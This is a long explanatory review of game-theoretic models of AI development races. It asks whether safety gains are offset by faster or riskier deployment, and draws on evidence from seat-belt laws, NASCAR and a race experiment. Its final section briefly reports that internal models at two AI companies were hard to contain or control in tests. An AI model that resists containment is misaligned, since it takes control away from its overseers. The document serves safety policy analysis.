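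Suppose that I is 10, D is 100 and q is one half. The developers deploy once V reaches 20, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. At V = 60, for example, a developer expects to lose 30 if it deploys first and 50 if its rival does. If D doubles to 200, the expected losses become 80 and 100, and the advantage of going first is still 20.

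Both developers would be better off if neither deployed yet. But if both planned to wait until V reached 120, each could gain by deploying just before the other, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier point down to V = 20. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect peace to continue. Waiting is then worth zero instead of −(1 − q)D, so the trigger for a first strike is (I + (1 − q)D)/q. This trigger is 120 with the same numbers, and it rises with D.

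The two models give different results about danger because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one developer holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, and the world is in just as much danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down makes the world safer at once, and its rival may slow down too after catching up. In their model, a slight lead also raises profits only slightly, whereas in Tan's, being first by a moment wins everything. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a result similar to Tan's when a developer is level with or behind a rival that will race no matter what. Slowing down then cannot reduce the hazard, because the rival's capability determines it.

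Tan's assumption fits a race settled by a single, irreversible deployment, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a long period in which developers release one system after another and can watch each other. A race could start with such a period and end with a single deployment that settles it.

Tan also concludes that "warning shots", or disasters that people survive, will not slow the race by themselves. They might convince developers that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect the trigger. They would help only if they led governments to change the payoffs. This conclusion is too strong even within the model, because developers could also learn from a warning shot that their systems are less likely to be safe. If their estimate of q fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the trigger would rise from 20 to 40, because an unsafe system wins no prize.

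A larger D can even speed up deployment if each developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45%. Each therefore expects that going first would reduce the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 when D is 100. The trigger falls from 20 to 10. If D is 200, it falls to zero, and both developers deploy immediately because each thinks the other's system is more dangerous.

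Faster safety learning raises q at every date, which lowers the trigger and brings deployment forward. If V stays at 20, developers deploy as soon as q reaches one half, however quickly they learn. Doubling the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 a year then halves the wait from 6.9 years to 3.5 and leaves the chance of disaster at 50%, so the earlier deployment fully offsets the safety gain. If V starts at 12 and grows by 5% a year, the same doubling brings deployment forward from 8.1 years to 5.2. The chance of disaster falls from 44% to 36%, but it would have fallen to 20% if the date had stayed the same, so earlier deployment cancels nearly two thirds of the safety gain.

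In Tan's model, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety research therefore doesn't favour restraint. Developers in Tan's model have no safe level of capability to stay at while they wait, and they earn nothing until they deploy, so faster research only makes the risk of deploying worth taking sooner.

Danger does restrain Tan's developers if part of the loss falls only on the one that deploys. Tan suggests that developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification. The penalty would have to be twice D to make a developer wait as long as is best for the two together, and Tan acknowledges that no one could pay that if D is global ruin. Sharing the prize equally would also work, since neither developer would then have a reason to go first. Monitoring lets a developer be careful if it sees that its rival is years away, but may lead it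 to rush out an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to deploy.

### Testing first, or letting a rival go first

Developers can also learn about safety by testing a system before release, or by watching what happens when a rival releases one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models both. Each of two developers has a system that is unsafe with probability u. A developer can deploy its system in the first period, or test it first and decide in the second. A developer alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses L from an unsafe one, which comes off the market after one period. If both deploy at the same time, they split the market and the losses. A developer that deploys a safe system first keeps a share k of the market when its rival enters later.

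The following payoffs are for one developer when L is 1, k is 0.9, tests are perfect, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe:

| Chance the systems are unsafe, u | Both wait | It alone deploys early | Only its rival deploys early | Both deploy early | Equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.15 | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.05 | both wait | 0% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | either | 0% or 60% |
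| 55% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.18 | both early | 55% |
| 30% | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.55 | both early | 30% |

Cutting the chance that the systems are unsafe from 70% to 55% raises the chance of disaster from zero to 55%. At 70%, deploying without a test is too risky, so both developers test first. At 55%, the advantage of being first outweighs the risk, so both skip a test that would have caught every unsafe system. Each gets a payoff of 0.18 when it could have had 0.23. A developer with no rival would still have waited for the test. At 60%, a developer deploys early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out.

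Developers are more tempted to deploy early when their systems use similar technology. If one system being safe means that the other is safe too, a developer with a safe system is sure to face a competitor later, so a head start is worth more. If the two systems' risks were independent, the developers could still both wait at u = 55%.

Better tests instead encourage developers to wait, as faster safety research does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose a lone developer's system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and its tests catch 70% of unsafe systems. The developer earns more by deploying immediately, so the chance of disaster is 55%. If the tests catch 90%, the developer prefers to wait and deploy only if they find no problem, which lowers the chance of disaster to 5.5%. Better tests also weaken the incentive to deploy early when there are two developers, but the table shows that competition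 can still lead them to do so even when the tests are perfect.

When tests are less reliable and being first matters less, a developer may prefer to let its rival take the risk. Suppose tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, k is 0.6, the systems are again both safe or both unsafe, and u is 56%. In equilibrium, one developer deploys early and the other watches. The developer that watches expects to earn 0.18 and the one that deploys expects 0.14, because the watcher can learn from its rival's mistake without bearing the loss. At u = 59%, neither wants to deploy early, although together they would earn more if they did. Choi and colleagues count this as too little early deployment, but it is safer for people outside the race, because the chance of disaster is 21% if both developers test first and 59% if they deploy early.

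Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe system does limited damage before its developer withdraws it, so rivals survive and can learn from the mistake. That gives them a reason to wait, but the reason does not apply to a disaster that ends the race.

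## If developers must divide resources between speed and safety, is extra safety spending cancelled?

Developers in a race usually cancel only part of the extra safety spending, although how much they cancel depends heavily on how the spending improves safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers cannot spend resources on safety. Real developers improve safety by using staff, money and computing power that could have made them faster, and in several models developers divide a budget between speed and safety.

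### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each developer divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a developer's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. If more developers share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once somebody builds it.

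Developers expect to gain from AGI on average only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect to lose from it but race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster harms a developer whether or not it is in the race, so it may as well try to win. Tan's states deploy too early for the same reason.

A small version with the same ingredients, though not the paper's own equations, reproduces these results. Each developer spends a share s of its resources on speed and the rest on safety, and the winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability s. A developer gets 100 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival does, and −100 in a disaster. It discounts the future at 5% a year. Its chance of finishing at any moment is proportional to what it spends on speed, and if all the developers spent everything on speed, the wait for AGI would average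 four years. For n equal developers, the equilibrium solves

(3n − 1)s² + (1 − n + 4ρ)s = ρ,

where ρ is 0.2n, or 0.02n if everybody has ten times the resources.

| Developers | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Average payoff to each when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 65 | 8% |
| 2 | 23% | 16 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
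| 5 | 27% | −12 | 28% |
| 10 | 28% | −21 | 31% |

With more rivals, a developer can take more wins from others, and its own caution does less to make the outcome safe. The critical number here is three. In a race of five, each developer expects to lose 12 when AGI arrives. A developer that dropped out while the others carried on as before would expect to lose 27, because it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize.

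In the last column, the effect of resources changes sign at the critical number, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find. When developers expect to gain from AGI, they hurry partly because they are impatient. Extra resources bring AGI sooner anyway, so they can put a larger share into safety. When developers expect to lose from AGI, each has a reason to hold back to postpone the loss. Better-funded rivals shorten that delay, so holding back achieves less. In the small version, the effect is large only for a lone developer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

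The paper's abstract lists results on the number of developers, resources and policy, but none on what happens when safety spending becomes more productive. In the small version, the effect depends on the kind of improvement. Suppose first that each unit of safety spending achieves 25% more, so that spending 80% of the budget on safety would remove all risk. The chance of disaster falls from 23% to 7% with two developers and from 27% to 12% with five. It would have fallen to 4% and 8% if the developers had kept dividing their budgets the same way, so they cancel about a sixth of the gain by shifting spending from safety to speed.

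Suppose instead that an advance halves the danger of any given split. Developers then roughly double what they spend on speed. With two developers, the chance of disaster falls from 22.9% to 22.1%, but with five it rises from 26.7% to 27.3%. This advance makes it less worthwhile to move money into safety, whereas the first made it more worthwhile. Halving the danger has exactly the same effect on risk as increasing everyone's resources, so it raises the risk when there are more developers than the critical number.

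Extra developers do not add danger in every model. In the 2013 model, they can reduce it when each developer knows only its own capability. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) finds that a race is dangerous only if it has at least two competitors, but that adding more makes everyone less reckless.

### Compute prices and subsidies

Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model have no fixed budget. They buy as much computing power, or compute, as they find worthwhile. If a developer uses X_p units on performance and X_s on safety, then

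performance = B × X_p^β

odds of not causing a disaster = A × X_s^α ÷ performance^θ.

The exponents β and α describe how well performance and safety, respectively, improve with compute. A and B are productivity levels, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster.

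Cheaper compute lets developers buy more for both safety and performance. If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both one half and the odds start at 4 to 1. With θ = 2, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1, because the added performance raises the risk by more than the added safety lowers it. With θ = 0.5, they rise to 4.8 to 1. Developers also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find that this doesn't change whether the odds rise or fall. For equal developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

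Nobody has measured θ for the systems that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, as an example of safety keeping up. That finding concerns chatbots giving harmful answers, so it is weak evidence about systems that could escape control.

A subsidy for one developer can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on its size. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer can win while spending heavily on safety. The chance of disaster then approaches zero, provided that developers would lose more than the prize in a disaster. A small subsidy can raise the risk unless θ is low, because it makes extra performance cheaper without ending the competition. The result for large subsidies also assumes that developers want performance only to win. A developer that valued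 a more powerful system for its own sake might keep increasing performance after its rivals had given up.

If only a modest subsidy is available, it matters who gets it. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners on safety. When θ is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the less productive one, because it relieves the leader of some competitive pressure. At still higher values of θ, giving no subsidy is safest.

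Helping the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either. Suppose that one developer correctly thinks safety is expensive, its rival thinks it is cheap, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising the careful developer is safer than subsidising the rival if the rival's error is extreme, but can be less safe if the error is moderate. The rival may respond to the careful developer's subsidy by reducing safety to catch up, whereas the careful developer would give up less safety if the subsidy went to its rival. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many chosen values but did not prove them, so exceptions may exist between those values.

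All these subsidies pay for compute that a developer can use however it likes. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the research, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

When safety compute becomes more productive, developers in the model can offset part of the safety gain by spending more on performance. Suppose two equal developers each have 2 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, with α and β at one half, θ at 1 and no loss from a disaster beyond the prize. If A, the productivity of safety compute, doubled and spending stayed the same, those odds would rise to 4 to 1, and the chance that neither developer causes a disaster would rise from 44% to 64%. In the model's solution, however, the developers cut safety compute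 by 4% and increase performance compute by 82%. The odds then rise to only 2.9 to 1 and the chance of no disaster to 55%, so the developers cancel nearly half the gain.

### Requiring developers to spend more on safety

A government could stop developers from cutting the compute they use for safety by requiring a minimum share. Gan tests such a rule in the illustrative three-developer model. The developers compete during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its compute for safety, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and leaves the rest for customers.

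When developers race, each spends half its compute on research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, each spends only 0.06% on research and the period lasts 69 months. Such a small share is still enough to complete the takeoff in under six years because total compute doubles every six months.

Gan compares the two outcomes by asking how much danger a month of delay must remove before developers accept it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Developers bound by the common rule accept another month if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25%, enough to make up for receiving their payoffs a month later. A racing developer demands 8.3%:

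- 0.25% for the later payoff
- 0.50% because it counts only its own third of the danger
- 7.5% because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

The contest accounts for most of the total even though the developer that arrives first is not certain to win. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan then raises the safety share for every developer. The fourth column below shows the results of Gan's formulas for developers that keep their research share at 50%.

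| Required safety share | Research share when racing | Chance of disaster when racing | Chance of disaster if research had stayed at 50% | Chance of disaster under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

When the required safety share is 25%, the developers respond by raising research from 50% of their compute to 75%, which cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. Gan's result for more productive safety research is similar, with a faster race cancelling 26% to 34% of the gain. The requirement still lowers risk by more than 21 percentage points, but a common rule on research lowers it far more.

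At 25%, the developers have also reached a limit, because safety and research together use all their compute and leave none for customers. The model leaves out revenue from customers, which would make developers less willing to do this. A developer that needed that revenue to pay for its data centres would have less compute to move into research, and so would probably cancel less of the gain.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where extra safety compute should come from. It models a single developer and a regulator who limits how much service customers lose and how long each new capability may be delayed. Taking the compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If most of the extra safety work is also done early, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested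 that also cuts research. Because the model has no rivals, nobody in it takes more compute from customers to speed up.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

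In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. The accord's audits could reduce risk by getting developers to do more or better safety work, but developers would respond by speeding up. The table gives a rough limit to the benefit. Even if audits led every developer to spend five times as much of its compute on safety, the chance of disaster would be 53.6%. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so the results leave out any benefit they might have from stopping a dangerous release that more safety research would not have prevented.

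Making the accord's four requirements law would not change this result, since each developer would still choose its own speed. A voluntary promise to slow down would achieve little unless everyone kept it. If one developer adopted the 0.06% research share alone, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. According to UChicago Harris's more hopeful article, rivals should respond to such commitments by slowing down too. In Gan's model, they may instead speed up if the prize is small compared with what every developer keeps by surviving.

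Gan finds one other way to slow the race to its pace under the common rule: every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would move everyone closer to the danger. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on its judgment. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model does not predict how fast developers will race. If the contest were half as decisive, they would spend 8% on research and face a 49% chance of disaster. With four developers instead of three, they would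 spend 95% and face an 81% chance. Each developer also sets its research share only once, so unlike the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it cannot make slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same.

### When a provider's safety work replaces its customers'

Extra safety spending can be cancelled without any race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that sells access to a language model and several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots, that build products on it. The paper's analysis covers everyday failures, like toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

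The provider first trains its model on n units of safety data. Each company can then add k units of its own. The company's data suits its product better, so the total effective safety data is

k + n^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Accidents become rarer as this total grows, but each additional unit helps less. A company adds data until the next unit would cost more than it saves in accidents. That happens at a target total, k_m, which does not depend on who supplied the data. The company therefore adds k_m − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target.

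Suppose that ρ is one half and the target is 100:

| Provider's safety data | Its effective value to a company | Company's own data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Until the provider reaches the target alone, each company cuts its own effective safety work by exactly as much as the provider's rises. Crowding out is complete, so the companies' customers are no safer. Total effective safety work never falls, because a company that let it drop below 100 would lose more from accidents than it saved on data. Once a company's contribution reaches zero, it has nothing left to cut, so any further work by the provider raises the total.

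This affects whether a regulator should set a standard for the provider or for the finished product. If an audit requires the provider to use 6,400 units instead of 2,500, the companies cut back and the total stays at 100. Requiring each finished product to reach 120 raises the total, because the companies must make up whatever the provider leaves undone. Very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market or make companies give up the language model.

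Higher fines and cheaper safety data also work, because they raise the target itself. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, halving the companies' cost of data raises the target from 100 to 141.

Competition tends to increase safety spending in Tsoy's model. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the companies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the companies' benefit in fees. In a race to build AGI, by contrast, spending on safety slows a developer down, and its rivals also benefit when it avoids a disaster.

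### Cutting safety or adding speed

Tsoy's companies crowd out the provider's work but do not offset it, because they have no race to put the savings into and Tsoy assumes that safety costs are too small to change their output much. Gan's developers can offset but not crowd out, because the rule fixes their safety share. They can respond only by taking compute from customers to go faster. Jensen and colleagues' developers can do both, but in the example with doubled productivity, almost all of the response was extra performance. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, crowding out and offsetting are the same decision, because the budget is fixed and whatever a developer takes from safety goes to speed.

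The small version of that last model shows how a race changes Tsoy's result. Suppose outsiders give every developer safety work worth 10% of its budget. If developers kept their own spending the same, the chance of disaster would fall from 23% to 13% with two developers and from 27% to 17% with five. Instead, with two developers, each moves 3.5% of its budget from safety to speed, and the chance of disaster falls only to 16%. With five, each moves 4%, and the chance falls only to 21%.

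These developers withdraw much less than Tsoy's companies would, because each extra unit of speed wins fewer additional races than the one before, whereas a company saves the same amount on every unit of data it doesn't buy. A rule against cutting their own safety budgets would preserve the whole benefit, since these developers have no other money to spend on speed. In Gan's model, the same rule would preserve only about three quarters of the benefit, because developers could still take compute from their customers.

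## Is there evidence that people and firms offset safety gains?

Drivers do offset safety gains, but the better studies find that they cancel only part of the benefit, and studies of ordinary drivers often find no clear offsetting. Almost all of the evidence is about drivers rather than companies. For AI developers, the evidence consists of public statements, press reports and a laboratory game with small stakes. These suggest that some developers were holding back by late 2026, but don't show what they would do if their systems became safer.

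### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that without these devices, 20% more people would die on the roads each year. Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 paper introduced offsetting to economics, found no such benefit in the death statistics.

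Peltzman used trends in the economy and other factors to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, then compared the estimate with the actual rate. In the paper, Peltzman was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman attributed this to better-protected drivers driving more dangerously. Peltzman's longer study for policymakers, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), concluded more mildly that drivers seemed to be taking somewhat more risk than before the rules.

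How much drivers seem to offset the gains from safety rules depends heavily on the estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose that drivers offset none of the gain, and that 100 people die with the rules in force when 120 would have died without them. If the estimate of deaths without the rules is a sixth too low, at 100, drivers will seem to have offset the whole gain.

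Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined groups that should have been separate. For example, Peltzman counted motorcyclists as people outside cars, so if more people took up motorcycling, deaths outside cars would rise even if car drivers behaved as before. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the results indicated that the rules had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found that drivers had offset some of the gain from safety devices, but that the devices' benefit was much larger than this offset.

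Peltzman told the Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his 1975 study was "a primitive piece of work" and that an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. He added that critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. But one critic, Robertson, concluded that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of how drivers behave.

### Seat-belt laws

American seat-belt laws provide a better test because states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that have not, instead of guessing what would have happened to the whole country. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if more of them die when drivers buckle up, worse driving is a likely cause.

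Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, published in 2003, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They had data on how many people actually wore seat belts, which most earlier studies lacked. But people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, and this can make seat belts look deadly. Cohen and Einav dealt with the problem in two steps. They first compared each state with itself over time, then counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. The estimates for car occupants changed as follows:

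| Comparison | Change in occupant deaths per mile when belt use rises by 1% |
|---|---|
| Between states | +0.11% |
| Within each state over time | −0.05% |
| Within each state, using only changes due to the laws | −0.13% |

By the last method, belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav argue that some earlier studies found offsetting because they did not deal with this problem. They reached the same conclusion from a smaller data set on the number of accidents.

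Their results still leave room for some offsetting. They estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. A rough calculation that assumes driving doesn't change gives a number close to the government's. Laboratory evidence indicated that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. At 45%, and with about 35,000 occupant deaths a year, the increase in belt use should save about 5,000 lives.

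Riskier driving could explain part of the difference, but so could who obeys the laws. Cautious people are more likely to comply and probably crash less often, so belts would save fewer of them. Counting deaths outside cars is also an imperfect test for riskier driving. Only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, which makes a small increase hard to detect, and drivers who speed on empty roads mostly endanger themselves and their passengers.

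*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. It found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced the death rate among occupants by 5% to 9%. The main estimates again show no effect on people outside cars, but a few alternative versions hint at offsetting. In three of the four versions that gave more weight to states with more people, deaths outside cars rose after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement.

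These results are hard to reconcile with full offsetting. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to return to it. If so, seat-belt laws would not permanently reduce occupant deaths unless something else changed the target. Partial offsetting remains possible, especially if it is small.

### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing is closer to a race model, since drivers compete for a prize and can improve their chances by taking risks. It also produces much cleaner data than ordinary roads. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Russell Sobel explains that in NASCAR, the main American stock-car organisation, researchers can observe the same drivers on the same tracks in similar weather as their cars become safer.

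Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR accident records from 1972 to 1993. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. To check that the result didn't come from changes in who was racing, they looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that these drivers also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

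Suppose a 10% safety improvement makes each accident 10% less likely to injure the driver, and drivers respond by driving 2% more recklessly, which causes 2% more accidents. Injuries then fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so drivers offset about a fifth of the gain. Andrew Maness found a larger response in 662 races from 1994 to 2013, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). A 10% safety improvement increased recklessness by up to 3.8%, which would offset up to about a third of the gain under the same assumptions.

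In *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010), Pope and Tollison studied what happened when NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. According to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. Pope and Tollison also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, who had no new protection. The drivers were safer overall but passed some of the danger on to others, as developers in a race model can.

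NASCAR's later record fits the same pattern, although the evidence is a simple comparison over time. After Dale Earnhardt died in a 2001 crash, NASCAR cushioned the track walls and improved the seats. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported five years later that drivers were having more accidents but fewer injuries, and that nobody had died in competition in 3,000 crashes.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell expects racing drivers to offset safety gains more than commuters do, because they give up more by being careful. A commuter who drives as if there were no danger saves only a few minutes. But part of the difference between the studies may reflect better data from racing, since a response of a few percent is much easier to detect on a racetrack than on a state's roads.

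The 2% figure does not carry over directly to AI. A racing driver who crashes may lose the race and the car without being hurt, and a head restraint doesn't prevent those losses. Suppose injury accounts for only a fifth of a driver's expected loss from a crash. Cutting the risk of injury by 10% then reduces that expected loss by just 2%, so 2% more recklessness would be a strong response. In most AI race models, a disaster destroys the whole prize, so making disaster less likely removes more of the reason to be careful than a head restraint does.

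### Slow responses

Ordinary drivers do respond when a change in danger is large and obvious. In Econlib's article, the economist David Henderson recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his seven-year-old daughter asked to unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book. He slowed to 55 before letting her. Sobel suspects that fewer people would tailgate if their cars had no seat belts and had a dagger on the steering wheel pointing at the driver's heart.

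Drivers rarely get such a clear signal from a new safety device. Trammell suggests they may learn that their cars are safer only by seeing fewer friends and relatives get injured, or by watching many advertisements. They then need time to change their habits, and governments may take longer still to raise speed limits. A short study can therefore miss most of the offsetting. In a longer study, researchers have to separate the offsetting from the effects of other changes over the same years.

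Building Speed reports that after Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims were 40% lower for six weeks and then returned to normal, while deaths took two years to return to their earlier level. The switch had probably made drivers more cautious until the new side felt familiar. The timing of a measurement can therefore matter a lot, since one taken after a month would have shown a large improvement in safety.

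Anderson and colleagues checked how the effect of seat-belt laws changed over time. Strict laws reduced the death rate among occupants by about 5% in the year they took effect and by more than 8% after four years or longer. If drivers had gradually offset the gain, the benefit should have shrunk. The result makes a large delayed response less likely, but it doesn't rule out slow offsetting, because more people may have started wearing belts over the same years.

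### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment run in 2024 and 2025. In it, 340 people completed an online game in pairs, each playing a company in a simplified AI race. In every round, they chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, as in the race described in *Humans Are More Diverse*. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

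The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played under only one of these maximums.

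Comparing the groups gives a rough estimate of offsetting. The risk in this table is the maximum multiplied by the average share of unsafe choices after the first round. The last column shows what it would have been if players in every group had chosen unsafe development as often as those facing the 90% maximum:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Average risk | Average risk with the same choices as at 90% |
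|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% | 51% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% | 34% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

Players facing a maximum risk of 60% chose unsafe development no more often than those facing 90%, so they showed no sign of offsetting. Players facing 10% did choose it more often, but this cancelled less than 2% of the reduction in risk from the 90% level. The game let them cancel at most about a tenth of the reduction, because their risk would have been 10% even if they had chosen unsafe development every time.

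The comparison between maximum risks of 90% and 60% is more informative because full offsetting was possible. Players at 60% would have needed to choose unsafe development about 85% of the time to face the same risk as those at 90%. The experimenters' model predicts an even stronger response. In equilibrium, players limited to four simple strategies always choose safe development when the maximum risk is 90% and always choose unsafe development when it is 60%, so lowering the maximum would raise the actual risk from zero to 60%.

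Real players behaved very differently from that prediction, largely because they were not careful at 90% and so had much less caution to give up than the model assumed. This is some evidence that race models can exaggerate offsetting by assuming that people respond to danger more precisely than they do. Professional developers, however, might calculate more carefully than people playing for a few pounds.

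The experiment is a better test of how people respond to a rival than of how they respond to a safety gain. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high in the round after a rival chose it as in the round after a rival chose safe development. This was the most consistent pattern in the main analysis.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead. That result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The experimenters had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against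 treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

No player saw the game become safer, so the experiment could not show whether people change their behavior after a safety gain. The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing results from the others, and recruited a different mix of people for it. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment could not show how often people would have chosen unsafe development without one. Finally, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas offsetting is dangerous in race models because the disaster is shared.

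### Are AI developers holding back?

Developers can offset a safety gain only if danger is currently holding them back. In 2024, one reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that danger was holding AI developers back. The reader thought that none of them was giving up much for safety, and that they might continue at nearly full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster. Safety work would then make the race safer, with no offsetting increase in risk-taking. But the reader also thought it realistic that developers would become cautious later, and that earlier safety work would make them less cautious.

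Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but saw a good chance that this would change. The systems of 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so developers had little to fear from them. As systems became more capable, fear of disaster could stop developers from building or releasing some that they otherwise would.

There were signs of such a change in 2026. The heads of several American AI companies called for pacing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

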